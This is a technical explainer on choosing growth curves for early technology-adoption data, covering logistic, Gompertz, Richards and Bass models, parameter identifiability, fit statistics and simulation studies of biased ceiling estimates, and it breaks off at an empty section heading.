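# Choosing a growth curve from very early deployment data

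## Growth curves and early adoption data

A growth curve is a formula for how a quantity rises over time, such as the number of households with a telephone or the revenue from a new kind of software. Forecasters choose a curve, adjust its constants until it passes close to the observations, and extend it to predict future values. The method takes little work and needs no data beyond the series itself. However, Wagenvoort (2026), in *A brief exploration of S-curves*, an Oxford thesis on forecasting energy technologies, notes that forecasts are most useful early in a technology's spread, when they also depend most on the choice of curve.

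Suppose a yearly survey finds that 1.0%, 1.5%, 2.2%, 3.3% and 4.8% of the households in a region own an electric car. The local grid operator must now order transformers that can carry the load in year ten. Four curves pass through these figures. One is an exponential, which grows by a constant percentage forever. The others are S-shaped and level off at a ceiling that the forecaster has assumed.

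| % of households | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 3.3 | 4.8 | ? |
| Exponential | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 3.3 | 4.8 | 34 |
| Logistic, ceiling 100% | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 3.3 | 4.8 | 27 |
| Gompertz, ceiling 100% | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 4.7 | 16 |
| Logistic, ceiling 20% | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 4.7 | 15 |

The first two curves match the survey to one decimal place. The other two are off by a tenth of a point in two of the years, which is less than the sampling error of most surveys. But by year ten the highest forecast is more than double the lowest, and the grid company has to choose one of them to base its orders on.

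### The equations

Write Q for the level of the series and t for time. The exponential curve is

dQ/dt = kQ, with the solution Q(t) = Q₀e^(kt).

Q₀ is the level at time zero and k is the growth rate, the proportional increase per unit of time. In this equation, each existing unit brings in new ones at the same rate, however many there already are. Because growth compounds continuously, the example's k of 0.39 a year amounts to 48% growth from one survey to the next. The doubling time is ln 2/k, or about 0.69/k. In the example it is 1.8 years, whether the share rises from 1% to 2% or from 20% to 40%. By year 13 this curve has more than 100% of households owning an electric car, so actual growth must slow before then.

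A bracket that shrinks as the level rises does the job:

dQ/dt = kQ[1 − (Q/L)^β].

L is the ceiling, the level at which growth finally stops, and Q/L is the share of the ceiling reached. The exponent β sets how early the slowdown begins. With β = 1 the result is the logistic curve,

dQ/dt = kQ(1 − Q/L), with the solution Q(t) = L/(1 + e^(−k(t − t₀))),

where t₀ is the time at which the curve reaches half its ceiling. Percentage growth now falls in proportion to the share of the ceiling reached. Langrené, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The dynamics of innovation diffusion*, a survey of adoption models, describe the process behind it as a kind of contagion between people who have adopted and people who have not.

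While Q is a tiny fraction of L, the bracket is almost exactly 1 and the equation reduces to dQ/dt = kQ, which is exponential growth. An exponential is a logistic with an infinitely high ceiling. At 5% of the ceiling, with k = 0.40, the logistic grows at 46% a year and the exponential at 49%. The ceiling is hard to estimate early on because that small gap is its only effect on the data at that point.

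If the forecaster leaves β free, the equation gives the Bertalanffy–Richards curve,

Q(t) = L/(1 + e^(−βk(t − t₀)))^(1/β).

L and k keep their meanings, and t₀ still shifts the curve along the time axis. Biologists developed this curve to describe the growth of fish and other animals towards a ceiling. The parameter β, which is fitted to the data, sets how soon the ceiling starts to slow growth, and its value matters long before the ceiling is near. At 5% of the ceiling, the growth rate has fallen from its initial value by 5% if β = 1, 22% if β = ½ and 0.25% if β = 2.

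The Gompertz curve is the extreme case, in which β shrinks towards zero while the product βk stays fixed at some value b:

dQ/dt = bQ ln(L/Q), with the solution Q(t) = L·exp(−e^(−b(t − t₀))).

Here t₀ is the time at which the curve reaches about 37% of its ceiling, and b is the rate at which percentage growth declines, not the growth rate itself. With b = 0.10, as in the example, percentage growth shrinks by about a tenth each year. Because this decline starts at the very beginning, a Gompertz curve has no exponential phase. Its percentage growth rises without limit as the curve is traced back to very small shares. *Geometric analysis enables biological insight from complex non-identifiable models using simple surrogates*, a study of tumour growth models, caps the early rate because the experiments showed no such rapid early growth.

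The Bass model starts from people instead of a shape. If F is the fraction of eventual adopters who have already adopted, then

dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F), and the number of adopters so far is mF.

The ceiling m is the number of people who will ever adopt. The rate p covers people who adopt independently, and q covers people who imitate earlier adopters, so that p + qF is the chance, per unit of time, that someone who has not yet bought will do so. Starting from no adopters, the solution is

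F(t) = (1 − e^(−(p + q)t))/(1 + (q/p)e^(−(p + q)t)).

With p = 0 the equation is a logistic with growth rate q, but nobody would ever make the first purchase. With p above zero, adoption begins at pm a year and imitation takes over later. Langrené and colleagues give the time of peak sales as ln(q/p)/(p + q). For p = 0.03 and q = 0.40 a year, the peak comes six years after launch, when 46% of the eventual adopters have bought. If p is larger than q, sales are highest on the first day and fall from then on.

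Most of these formulas began outside technology. Benjamin Gompertz proposed his in 1825 as a law of human mortality, and Pierre-François Verhulst devised the logistic in 1838 for human populations. By the 1920s, forecasters were applying the Gompertz curve to tobacco sales, railway traffic and the demand for automobiles (Tjørve and Tjørve, 2017, *The use of Gompertz models in growth analyses, and new Gompertz-model approach*). In 1962, Everett Rogers named the groups of adopters, from "innovators" (the first 2.5%) to "laggards" (the last 16%). Frank Bass put the idea into an equation in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969) and tested it on eleven products. Fisher and Pry (1971) used the logistic in *A simple substitution model of technological change* to model how a new technology replaces an old one.

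### Inflection points and logarithmic axes

The inflection point is the moment when the absolute gain per period peaks. It occurs at half the ceiling on a logistic curve and at 1/e of the ceiling, about 37%, on a Gompertz curve. *Choosing a growth curve to model the Covid-19 outbreak* (2020) warns that the logistic's symmetry around this point may be too restrictive for some natural processes. On the Bertalanffy–Richards curve, the inflection point occurs at (1 + β)^(−1/β) of the ceiling, a formula that *A Bertalanffy-Richards growth model perturbed by a time-dependent pattern* (2024) gives in a different notation. This is 46% when β = ⅔. The constant t₀ marks the inflection point of this curve only when β = 1; otherwise the point lies at t₀ − ln(β)/(βk).

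In the electric-car example, the inflection point comes in year 8 for the low-ceiling logistic, year 12 for the high-ceiling logistic, and year 16 for the Gompertz curve. Two of the forecasts nearly agree for year 10, at 15% and 16%, but diverge afterwards. The low-ceiling logistic is already levelling off in year 10 and stands at 20% in year 20, while the Gompertz curve is still accelerating and reaches 53%.

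Doubling times lengthen along any S-shaped curve. A logistic curve never doubles again once it reaches half its ceiling, so it is risky to extrapolate "it doubles every two years" when a technology is already common.

A logarithmic axis, on which equal distances represent equal ratios, makes such slowing easier to see. Taking logarithms of the exponential gives ln Q = ln Q₀ + kt, a straight line with slope k. A logistic on the same axis is nearly straight at first and then bends towards the horizontal. *Electricity in international comparison* (2025) points out this kink in plots of a technology's share. A straight stretch therefore fits an exponential and the early part of a logistic equally well.

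Fisher and Pry used a different scale, which straightens the whole logistic. If f is the new technology's share of the market, ln[f/(1 − f)] rises along a line from start to finish. Peterka (1977), in *Macrodynamics of Technological Change*, describes how they put 17 substitutions on one graph this way, after rescaling each by its "takeover time", the years from a 10% share to a 90% share. That time was 58 years for synthetic against natural rubber and 10.5 years for basic-oxygen against open-hearth steel. Rubber was also the main outlier, because governments pushed the synthetic product during the Second World War. The scale has a catch for anyone with early data, though. It takes for granted that the new technology will end up with the whole market. Where the final level is unknown, the forecaster has to supply L before drawing the line, and the wrong L can still produce a line that looks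 straight over five points. (Both logistics in the table come from straight-line fits of exactly this sort.)

### What the series counts

"Adoption" can refer to several different series, and they do not all have a ceiling.

| Series | What it records | Natural upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Cumulative adopters | Everyone who has ever taken up the technology | The population |
| Current users | People who use it now | The population |
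| Sales per period | Units bought, often including replacements | None |
| Share of a population or market | A part of a whole | 100% |
| Revenue | Price times quantity | None |
| Capability score | Performance on a test | 100% if the score is a percentage of tasks; none for an open-ended scale |

A natural bound is only the highest value the ceiling could take. Ownership of electric cars cannot exceed 100% of households, but it may well stop at 20%. A count of cumulative adopters still includes people who have given up on the product, so it can never fall. The number of current users can, but no curve in this section allows for a decline. In the Bass model, first purchases rise to a peak and then drop, and only their running total traces an S. A forecaster who sees yearly sales flatten may therefore mistake this for saturation when about half of the eventual buyers are still to come. Langrené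 and colleagues describe a later version of the model that separates replacement purchases from first purchases, because the combined figure makes it hard to track how many people own the product.

What the data series counts matters as much. An article in Communications of the ACM fitted Bass curves to Tesla's cumulative sales from 2008 to 2020, both by car model and for the whole company. Each new model took over as sales of the previous one declined, so a forecaster with data on the Model S alone would have seen a market nearing saturation while the company's total kept rising. The same article separates diffusion, the spread of information about a technology, from adoption, the commitment to using it in everyday practice. A survey that asks whether people have ever tried a product measures something in between.

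Shares tend to be more predictable than totals. Peterka argues that outside forces, many of them unknown, push total production up and down, while the split between old and new technology changes much more regularly. But getting a total from a share requires a second forecast, so predicting the number of transformers also requires predicting the number of households.

The review *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024) records that forecasters use the same curves for technical performance. Imitation and the number of remaining buyers don't explain performance growth, so here the curve only describes the shape of the data. Bounded scores can mislead because a test can't register much further improvement once systems approach 100%, though the technology may be improving as fast as before. Open-ended measures avoid this problem. One example is an AI system's time horizon, which is how long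 humans take to complete tasks that the system solves with a stated probability, usually 50%.

### Fit, accuracy and ranges

The usual way to fit a curve is nonlinear least squares, which means choosing the parameters that minimise the squared distance between the curve and the data. A small distance shows that the curve can describe the data used to fit it, but not that it can predict other observations. Extra flexibility helps only with description. The Bertalanffy–Richards curve contains the logistic as a special case, so its best fit can never be worse than the logistic's. But it has four parameters, so five yearly observations leave almost nothing to check it against. Wagenvoort warns that S-curves fit past data so easily that the usual measures of fit can hide poor forecasts.

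Some of the classic evidence for these curves shows how well they fit past data. Fisher and Pry's abstract reports that their model matches "existing data in a wide variety of substitutions remarkably well", but those substitutions were already complete or well advanced. Judging a curve's forecasts requires a backtest, which means fitting the curve to the early part of a past series and scoring it on the rest.

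A forecast can be a point forecast, which is a single number such as 27% of households in year ten, or a range with a probability, such as a 90% chance of an outcome between two stated values. The range can be very wide. Wagenvoort's central forecast for solar power in 2050 is roughly 80 petawatt-hours a year, with a 90% range from 13 to 470. Many published figures are projections rather than forecasts. They show what would follow from stated assumptions, without assigning a probability to those assumptions.

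Forecast ranges deserve as much suspicion as good fits. Standard software usually calculates the margin of error for a fitted curve as if the curve were the right one, so the margin leaves out the disagreement between the rows of the table above. Ranges are calibrated if they contain the outcome as often as stated, which for 90% ranges is nine times in ten. Ranges that are too wide are therefore as miscalibrated as ranges that are too narrow. Testing calibration takes a large number of forecasts with known outcomes, because even a calibrated forecaster should expect one outcome in ten to fall outside a 90% range.

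## Why early observations do not determine the ceiling

With k = 0.5 a year, a logistic at 5% of its ceiling grows at a rate of k(1 − Q/L) = 0.475, against 0.5 for an exponential. If each yearly figure has a random error of about 5%, a growth rate calculated from two consecutive figures has an error of about 0.07, nearly three times the difference between the two rates.

Levels are no easier to tell apart. For an exponential and a logistic with the same k and the same starting level Q₀,

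exponential ÷ logistic = 1 + (Q₀/L)(e^(kt) − 1).

The exponential's lead is therefore about equal to its own level divided by L. The following series all start at 10 with k = 0.5:

| Ceiling | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 6 | Year 12 | Year 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 16.5 | 27.2 | 44.8 | 73.9 | 201 | 4,034 | 220,265 |
| 20,000 | 10 | 16.5 | 27.2 | 44.7 | 73.7 | 199 | 3,359 | 18,336 |
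| 2,000 | 10 | 16.4 | 27.0 | 44.1 | 71.6 | 183 | 1,339 | 1,982 |

Suppose a forecaster has the five observations from year 0 to year 4. In year 4, the lowest series is 3% below the highest, but by year 20 the two differ by a factor of 111.

Forecasting is harder in practice than the table suggests, because the forecaster doesn't know k and has to estimate it from the same five numbers. An exponential that starts at 10.03 with k = 0.492 stays within 0.4% of the bottom row in all five years, because its slightly lower growth rate compensates for the slowdown. By year 20 this exponential reaches about 189,000, while the true level is 1,982. Even with random errors of only a third of 1%, a standard test at the 5% significance level would detect the slowdown only half the time. With errors of 5%, the same test would need more than 200 independent surveys a year to detect it that often.

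### A ridge of near-equal fits

The same refitting works for other ceilings. Each line gives the best fit for one assumed ceiling, using the first five values of the bottom row without noise.

| Assumed ceiling | Refitted k | Largest miss, years 0–4 | Year 5 | Year 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.525 | 1.2% | 109 | 499 |
| 1,000 | 0.508 | 0.4% | 113 | 996 |
| 2,000 (true) | 0.500 | 0 | 115 | 1,982 |
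| 20,000 | 0.493 | 0.4% | 117 | 18,100 |
| None | 0.492 | 0.4% | 118 | 189,000 |

For every ceiling from 1,000 to infinity, a small adjustment to k gives a curve that passes within 0.4% of the data. On a map with one parameter along each axis and goodness of fit as the height, these combinations of ceiling and k form a long, almost level ridge. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, plot the size of the error instead, so the ridge becomes a "trench" of equally good fits. Least-squares software reports the single best point on the ridge, but a small change in the noise can move that point a long way.

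Early observations barely depend on the ceiling, L, so they do not determine it. *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (Sharp, Browning and colleagues, 2021) gives the derivatives of the logistic solution. They imply that raising the growth rate, k, by 1% raises the level Q at time t by about kt(1 − Q/L)%, while raising L by 1% raises it by about (Q/L)(1 − e^(−kt))%. In year 4 of the example, these come to 1.9% and 0.03%, so the observations are about sixty times more sensitive to the growth rate than to the ceiling. The reverse is true near the plateau, where the level hardly responds to k and rises by about 1% when L rises by 1%.

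A parameter is structurally identifiable if unlimited, perfect data would fix its value, and practically identifiable if the available data do so. The logistic curve's ceiling is structurally identifiable, since three noise-free values are enough to calculate it. However, *Structural and Practical Identifiability of Phenomenological Growth Models for Epidemic Forecasting* (2025) warns that structural identifiability does not imply practical identifiability.

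Epidemic models have the same ridge. In *Limits of epidemic prediction using SIR models* (2021), Melikechi, Young and colleagues simulated an outbreak with an infection rate of 0.21 a day and a recovery rate of 0.07, added noise, and re-estimated both rates 1,000 times. The estimates fell along a line where the difference between the two rates, which is the outbreak's early growth rate, was nearly constant. The ratio of the infection rate to the recovery rate was 3 in the simulation, but the estimates of it ranged from 1.88 to 5.01. Under the usual formula, the epidemic starts to shrink once about 47% of the population is immune if the ratio is 1.88, and about 80% if it is 5.01.

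*Parameter uncertainty in dynamical models* (Karami, Smirnova and colleagues, 2026) simulated a generalised logistic 500 times for each length of data series. The final size was the least certain of the three estimated parameters. In some settings its range widened as growth began to slow, and it narrowed sharply only with data from after the peak in new cases.

Fits along the ridge can still give similar forecasts for the near future. In the table above, the forecasts for year 5 range only from 109 to 118, because that value depends mostly on recent growth, which every fit has to match. *Parameter Estimation and Uncertainty Quantification for Systems Biology Models* (2019) states that a model can often predict reliably even when the data identify only some of its parameters. A forecast for next year may therefore be reliable even if a forecast for year 20 from the same fitted curve is not.

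Early data rule out very low ceilings, because a series slows visibly as it approaches its limit. With errors of 5%, the five observations exclude a ceiling of 100 but not one of 200, which is less than three times the last observation. The data therefore give a lower bound for L, where the ridge ends, but no upper bound.

### The form of the slowing term

So far the forecaster has at least known that the curve is a logistic. Sandberg and colleagues drop this assumption and write

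dQ/dt = kQ·H(Q),

where the slowing term H is close to 1 at low levels and falls to zero at the ceiling. For the logistic, H is 1 − Q/L. Nothing in the early data requires that straight-line decline. Their counterexample keeps H at exactly 1 until the series reaches half its ceiling, then lowers it in a straight line to zero. The result is a perfectly good S-shaped curve whose first part is purely exponential.

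With such a curve, even noise-free early data cannot determine the ceiling. In the first example, the series without a ceiling reaches 73.9 in year 4. Any ceiling above 148 would have produced the same five numbers, and weekly or daily readings over those four years would also have been the same. The Bertalanffy–Richards family includes an even more abrupt case. *A closer look at parameter identifiability, model selection* (2023) notes that as the exponent β goes to infinity, the curve becomes an exponential that stops growing when it reaches the ceiling.

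Growth can slow abruptly for ordinary reasons. *Geometric analysis enables biological insight from complex non-identifiable models using simple surrogates* describes small balls of tumour cells that take in nutrients through their surface. As long as nutrients can diffuse to the centre, every cell can divide. Once the ball is too thick for that, the core starves and growth slows. A biologist who measured the balls only before that point would have no evidence about the process that eventually limits their growth.

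A technology's early sales come from Rogers's innovators and early adopters, but its ceiling depends mostly on people who have not yet had the chance or the wish to buy. Sandberg and colleagues argue that if these groups behave differently, early data contain no information about the inflection point or the ceiling. They illustrate this with two simulated epidemics, each in a population split into groups of 10% and 90%. The groups' immunity and incubation periods differ between the two simulations, but the case counts match for 18 days and then diverge sharply.

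Estimating the shape parameter β from the data, instead of fixing it in advance, creates a second ridge. *A cautionary tale of model misspecification and identifiability* (2025) reports that β and the growth rate trade off against each other when both are free, and that modellers commonly avoid this by setting β to 1. The resulting logistic curve is identifiable but may be the wrong model. *A Symmetry-based Framework for Model Selection of Coral Reef Population Growth Models* (2023) shows how much the choice of curve affects even the estimated growth rate. For the same record of coral regrowing on an Australian reef, the estimated timescale of growth was 712 days with a Gompertz curve, 400 with a logistic and 259 with a Bertalanffy–Richards curve.

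The growth rate that early data identify is therefore the rate observed over those years. The constant k in a particular formula is the growth rate extrapolated back to a level of zero, and its value depends on the formula.

Fixing the shape of the curve narrows the margin of error, which Sandberg and colleagues call "spurious certainty". *Predictive power of non-identifiable models* gives an example from cell signalling, where a two-step model was trained on data from a four-step process. Under a new pattern of stimulation, the two-step model's predictions were wrong, but its 80% band was about as narrow as the correct model's.

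### Faster-than-exponential growth

The same problem affects curves that bend upwards. Suppose percentage growth rises over time as k/(1 − t/T), which gives

Q(t) = Q₀(1 − t/T)^(−kT).

This curve becomes infinite at time T, so no real series can follow it that far. With Q₀ = 10, k = 0.5 and T = 50, an ordinary exponential with k = 0.521 stays within 1.1% of it from year 0 to year 4. Five observations with errors of 5% could therefore fit either a curve that levels off at 200 or one that becomes infinite in year 50.

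In *Prediction accuracy and sloppiness of log-periodic functions*, Brée, Challet and Peirano (2010) tested how well T can be estimated for a related curve, the log-periodic power law. This curve adds oscillations to the rise, and some analysts use it to date stock-market crashes. They generated 1,000 artificial series from it, with noise modelled on Hong Kong's Hang Seng index before the 1987 crash. Averaged over all the series, estimates made about 60 trading days ahead gave the right date. For a single series, however, the standard deviation of the estimate was about half the time remaining, so a 95% range ran from the present day to twice the true waiting time, even though the fitted curve was the same type that had generated the data.

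Estimates of this kind can also depend heavily on the last few observations. *Significance of log-periodic precursors to financial crashes* quotes a test by the economist James Feigenbaum, who removed the final year of data before a crash and refitted the curve. The new fit put the crash in June 1986, shortly after the shortened series ended and well before the actual date. The method's developers replied that they would have rejected this fit because another of its parameters was meaningless.

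### Fit statistics in short series

Forecasters often compare curves by R², the share of the variation in the data that a curve accounts for. In the five-observation example, the refitted exponential has an R² of 0.99996 on the series with a ceiling of 2,000, while the true curve has an R² of 1. Any steadily rising curve with two free parameters will have a very high R² on five steadily rising points, so R² barely distinguishes between such curves.

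A close fit doesn't guarantee correct parameter estimates in longer series either. *Geometric analysis enables biological insight from complex non-identifiable models using simple surrogates* fitted a logistic to noise-free output from a more detailed tumour model and obtained an R² of 0.998, but the estimated growth rate was 21% too high. The estimated ceiling was almost exactly right, but those data ran until growth had nearly stopped.

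The Akaike information criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) try to correct for flexibility by charging each curve for its parameters. With n observations, p parameters and a sum of squared errors S, and leaving out constants, the usual forms are

AIC = n ln(S/n) + 2p and BIC = n ln(S/n) + p ln n.

The forecaster picks the curve with the lower value. With five observations, AIC prefers the logistic to the exponential if the extra parameter cuts the squared error by at least 33%. For BIC the threshold is 28%. (BIC has a reputation as the stricter of the two, but that holds only from eight observations upwards.)

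Chance alone produces cuts of this size quite often, because fitting a logistic to five points leaves only two degrees of freedom for the errors. If growth is truly exponential and the errors are 5%, AIC selects the logistic in roughly 21% of series. If growth is truly logistic with a ceiling of 2,000, it does so in roughly 25%. AIC therefore selects the logistic almost as often when there is no ceiling as when there is one. Spreading ten observations over the same four years changes the figures to about 13% and 16%. A version of AIC for small samples adds 2K(K + 1)/(n − K − 1), where n is the number of observations and K counts the parameters plus the error variance. For a logistic and five observations, K is 4, so the denominator is zero and the correction is undefined.

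AIC will usually favour the exponential curve here because that curve has fewer parameters, which is weak evidence against a ceiling. *Is Ockham's razor losing its edge?* argues that simplicity improves predictions if the simplifying assumptions are right and harms them if they are wrong. The exponential's simplifying assumption is that growth never slows, which is the point in dispute.

Both criteria can work well with richer data. *Parameter estimation and model selection for stochastic differential equations for biological growth* (2023) found AIC "exceptionally effective" at identifying the curve behind simulated series. For data from a Gompertz process, the Gompertz model had an AIC of −919 and the logistic model −283. A gap of more than 600 requires a long series or very little noise. Sandberg and colleagues quote Nigel Meade and Towhidul Islam, who also simulated data from known processes,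 in 1998, but concluded that measures of fit alone "give inadequate guidance for model identification".

### Series that do reveal a ceiling

It would be wrong to conclude that a ceiling is always invisible until growth stops. If the curve really is a logistic, the slowdown becomes easier to detect with every year of data. For the series with a ceiling of 2,000, this is the largest random error at which the standard test would find it in half of all attempts:

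| Yearly data up to | Share of the ceiling reached | Largest tolerable error |
|---|---|---|
| Year 4 | 4% | 0.3% |
| Year 6 | 9% | 1.5% |
| Year 8 | 22% | 5% |

Precise records, such as a complete register of network connections, can therefore show slowing much sooner than a survey can. But detecting a slowdown is easier than measuring the ceiling. At the tolerances in the table, a typical 95% range for L would run from about 1,000 to infinity.

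Estimating a ceiling from a visible slowdown also requires knowing the form of the curve. Suppose percentage growth has halved while a series rose from 10 to 100. If the curve is logistic, percentage growth is proportional to 1 − Q/L, where Q is the current level and L is the ceiling, and the estimated ceiling is 190. If it is a Gompertz curve, percentage growth is proportional to ln(L/Q), and the estimated ceiling is 1,000. The estimate depends mostly on the choice of curve, so a forecaster needs good independent reasons for that choice before using it.

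The form of the curve matters much less once the data include the plateau. *Making Predictions Using Poorly Identified Mathematical Models* (Simpson and Maclaren, 2024) fitted a Bertalanffy–Richards curve to more than a decade of coral regrowth. Even with β free, the 95% range for the ceiling was 78% to 86% of the reef's area, while the growth rate was uncertain by a factor of nearly ten. In *Microbial Primer*, data from a laboratory culture of algae that had stopped growing gave a ceiling between 3.1 and 3.4 million cells per millilitre. Both ceiling estimates are precise, but they come from complete growth curves.

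Slowing can also be temporary. *Predictability* (Castro, Ares and colleagues, 2020) modelled Covid-19 in Spain with data up to 29 March 2020, when growth in active cases was already slowing under the lockdown. The model fitted the past data well, yet gave only a 26% chance that the measures then in force would produce a peak. In the other 74% of cases, growth was only passing from a fast exponential to a slower one. The peak came around 18 April, after Spain had tightened the lockdown on 30 March. Even when the model was fitted to artificial data without any errors, the range of possible futures widened rapidly.

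One rule of thumb is that forecasts become reliable once a series has passed a third of its ceiling. Sandberg and colleagues take this rule from an early paper on Covid-19, but point out that the paper badly underestimated the final levels and so overestimated how far along the curve the series was. The rule is usable only if the forecaster knows the ceiling from a source other than the fit.

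## Simulations in which the true curve is known

It may take decades to check the ceiling of a logistic fitted to a young technology, but in a simulation the researcher sets the true ceiling. The researcher picks a curve and its parameters, calculates the yearly values, adds random errors, deletes everything after some early date and fits a curve to the rest. Repeating this thousands of times with fresh errors shows how widely the estimates scatter around the truth and whether they are biased, meaning systematically too high or too low. The ridge of near-equal fits accounts for the scatter, but it does not by itself explain why several simulation studies report ceilings that are typically too low.

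### Drifting estimates in the Bass model

In *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models*, Van den Bulte and Lilien (1997) started from three patterns in published fits of the Bass model. The estimated ceiling m was often close to the number of people who had already adopted by the last observation. The estimated imitation rate q tended to fall as researchers added later data, and also as the estimated ceiling rose. Taken at face value, the pattern in m would mean that analysts repeatedly happened to study products whose markets were nearly saturated.

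They then refitted the model to twelve real innovations, adding later observations step by step. The model treats m, q and the independent adoption rate p as constants, but on average a 10% rise in the observed number of adopters went with a rise of about 5% in the estimate of m, a fall of about 10% in q and a rise of about 15% in p. If these effects compound, a doubling of adopters raises the estimated market by about 40% and cuts q by more than half.

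With real products, estimates of m can rise and estimates of q can fall over time because the model leaves out population growth, changes in prices and advertising, or differences between buyers. The simulation rules out these explanations because its data come from the Bass model itself. The estimates still drifted by about the same amounts. They were also biased, and the bias was larger with noisier data, fewer observations or a larger missing part of the curve. Under conditions typical of marketing data, m and p could each be 20% too low and q 30% too high. Van den Bulte and Lilien attribute this to data that are too uniform to separate three parameters, which is the same problem as the ridge. To check whether a missing factor was responsible, they also tried more flexible models on six of the real innovations, but the estimates drifted more.

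The drift can go the other way, as Bemmaor and Lee (2002), in *The Impact of Heterogeneity and Ill-Conditioning on Diffusion Model Parameter Estimates*, showed. They generated data from a more general curve, which in the symbols of the Bass model is

F(t) = (1 − e^(−(p + q)t))/(1 + (q/p)e^(−(p + q)t))^α.

With α = 1 this is the Bass solution. The exponent α describes how much people differ in their readiness to buy and sets the skew of the sales curve. When α is below 1, people differ more than in the Bass model, and a Bass fit to early data gives weak imitation and a large market. As more data arrive, the estimates of p and the ceiling fall and the estimate of q rises. When α is above 1, people are more alike, and the estimates drift in the direction that Van den Bulte and Lilien found.

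The technical appendix by Bemmaor and Lee lists Bass estimates for twelve real series as observations accumulate. Between the first fit and the last, the estimated ceiling rose in seven series and fell in five. For CT scanners, it rose from 30% of the market to 41% as the record grew from 11 half-yearly observations to 18, even though sales had already peaked in the ninth. For ultrasound machines, it fell from 100% to 80% in three years. So a forecaster can't correct a Bass forecast by always raising the ceiling. Whether to raise or lower it depends on the skew, and early data contain little information about the skew.

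Fitting the more general curve from the outset might seem the obvious remedy. In the simulations it did forecast better than the Bass model up to three periods ahead, although its parameters sometimes drifted more, even on data that the general curve had itself generated. The real series gave a mixed result. Averaged over the series, the general curve's error was 27% smaller within the fitted data and 8% smaller one period ahead, but 17% larger three periods ahead. A single series is responsible for that reversal. In one of two data sets on the adoption of corn, the general curve's error at three periods was about five times that of the Bass model, and without this series the general curve would be slightly ahead at that horizon too. (The averages are crude in any case, because the series have different units and the CT scanners dominate.)

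### Margins of error that are too narrow

Drifting estimates would do less harm if the reported margins of error were wide enough to cover the drift. Srinivasan and Mason (1986), in *Nonlinear least squares estimation of new product diffusion models*, criticised an earlier method for counting only sampling error, which made its margins far too small. They proposed nonlinear least squares instead and said it gives valid margins.

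Two decades later, Boswijk and Franses (2005), in *On the Econometrics of the Bass Diffusion Model*, tested that method and Bass's original regression on simulated data in which the size of the errors varies over a product's life. Both methods seriously overstated the precision of the estimates, and some estimates were substantially biased. Estimates from twelve series on the spread of compact discs showed the same type of bias. Boswijk and Franses also worked out the theory behind the usual significance test, which divides an estimate by its standard error and compares the result with a t-distribution. In their version of the Bass model, the ratio does not follow that distribution, even approximately, so the test may label an estimated ceiling significant when it is not.

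Monthly data give a forecaster more observations, but they also contain seasonal peaks, such as Christmas. Peers, Fok and Franses (2010), in *Modeling Seasonality in New Product Diffusion*, simulated monthly sales with seasonal peaks and cut some of the series 20% before the month of peak sales and others 20% after it. With a complete series, the ordinary Bass model recovered the true parameters even though it does not account for seasonality. With a truncated series, its estimates were biased and varied widely, although the random noise was close to zero. For example, if the last observation falls in a seasonal peak, the model overestimates the ceiling or the speed of adoption. Over the next twelve months, the ordinary model's forecast errors were more than twice those of the seasonal models, though it still predicted the general direction of sales correctly.

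Many of the fits to truncated series did not converge, especially where the data stopped before the peak. Peers and colleagues left those cases out of their averages. That is a reasonable way to compare models, but it makes early forecasting look easier than it is for someone who has only one series and can't discard it.

### The amount of data a fit needs

In *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, Alain Debecker and Theodore Modis tabulated the uncertainty of each logistic parameter from about 35,000 fits to simulated data. Their rule of thumb assumes that the series covers at least half of the S-curve and that each observation is accurate to better than 10%, so it doesn't apply to a technology at only 5% of its ceiling.

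Every fitting method also needs a minimum amount of data. Suppose N people will eventually adopt, the forecaster knows the exact time of each adoption so far, and the Bass model is correct. *The Limits to Learning a Diffusion Model* (2020) proves that the forecaster still needs at least N^(2/3) adoptions to learn N. For a product with a million eventual adopters, this is 10,000 adoptions, or 1% of the ceiling. For a hospital device with a thousand eventual buyers, it is 100, or 10%. If nearly all adoption comes from imitation, reaching N^(2/3) takes about two-thirds of the time to the peak, because growth is close to exponential until shortly before then. These minimums assume perfect records, and survey error raises them.

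A method can also reduce bias but make the estimates more scattered. *Consistent least squares estimation in population-size-dependent branching processes* (2022) simulated small populations with a capacity of 100 and estimated that capacity after 25 generations, when most of the populations were still well below it. One least-squares method gave a median estimate of about 80. A second method's estimates were usually higher and less biased, but occasionally one was enormous, which made its average squared error larger than the first method's.

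### Logistic fits at 5% of the ceiling

A chapter of Wagenvoort's thesis, *Why S-curves underestimate the future*, simulates data from a known logistic curve. The true ceiling is 10,000, the growth rate k is 0.3 a year, and each series has 50 yearly observations. The random errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation σ of 0.1 on the Fisher–Pry scale, ln[f/(1 − f)], where f is the share of the ceiling reached. At low shares, this makes a typical observation about 10% too high or too low. Wagenvoort varied the position of the last observation from 1% to 95% of the ceiling and fitted 10,000 series at each position.

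The chapter compares two fitting methods. The matched method measures errors on the scale where they arise. For each candidate ceiling, it converts the data to the Fisher–Pry scale and finds the best straight line. It then chooses the ceiling with the smallest sum of squared distances from that line. Nonlinear least squares instead fits the curve to the raw levels. It gives a miss of 50 units the same weight at every level, but the errors grow with the level, so the last few observations dominate the fit.

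These are the estimates from series that stop at 5% of the true ceiling L:

| Method | Median estimate | Middle half of the estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Matched | 0.4L | 0.2L to 0.55L |
| Nonlinear least squares | 0.7L | 0.2L to 20L |

With the matched method, more than three-quarters of the forecasters would set the ceiling too low. The median estimate places the inflection point seven years after the last observation instead of ten. The typical forecast follows the true series until about 20% of the ceiling and then flattens. The median estimate of the growth rate, however, is within 1% of the true value at every stage of the curve.

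Wagenvoort reports that the bias in the estimated ceiling lasts until the data cover 30–40% of the curve, but this figure depends on the set-up. If the forecaster keeps old observations when adding new ones, instead of using a sliding 50-year window, the bias disappears by 25%. For a Gompertz curve, it disappears by 20%. With only 20 observations and five times the noise (σ = 0.5), the median estimate of the ceiling was too high at every stage, even when the data covered 95% of the curve.

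### Low medians and high means

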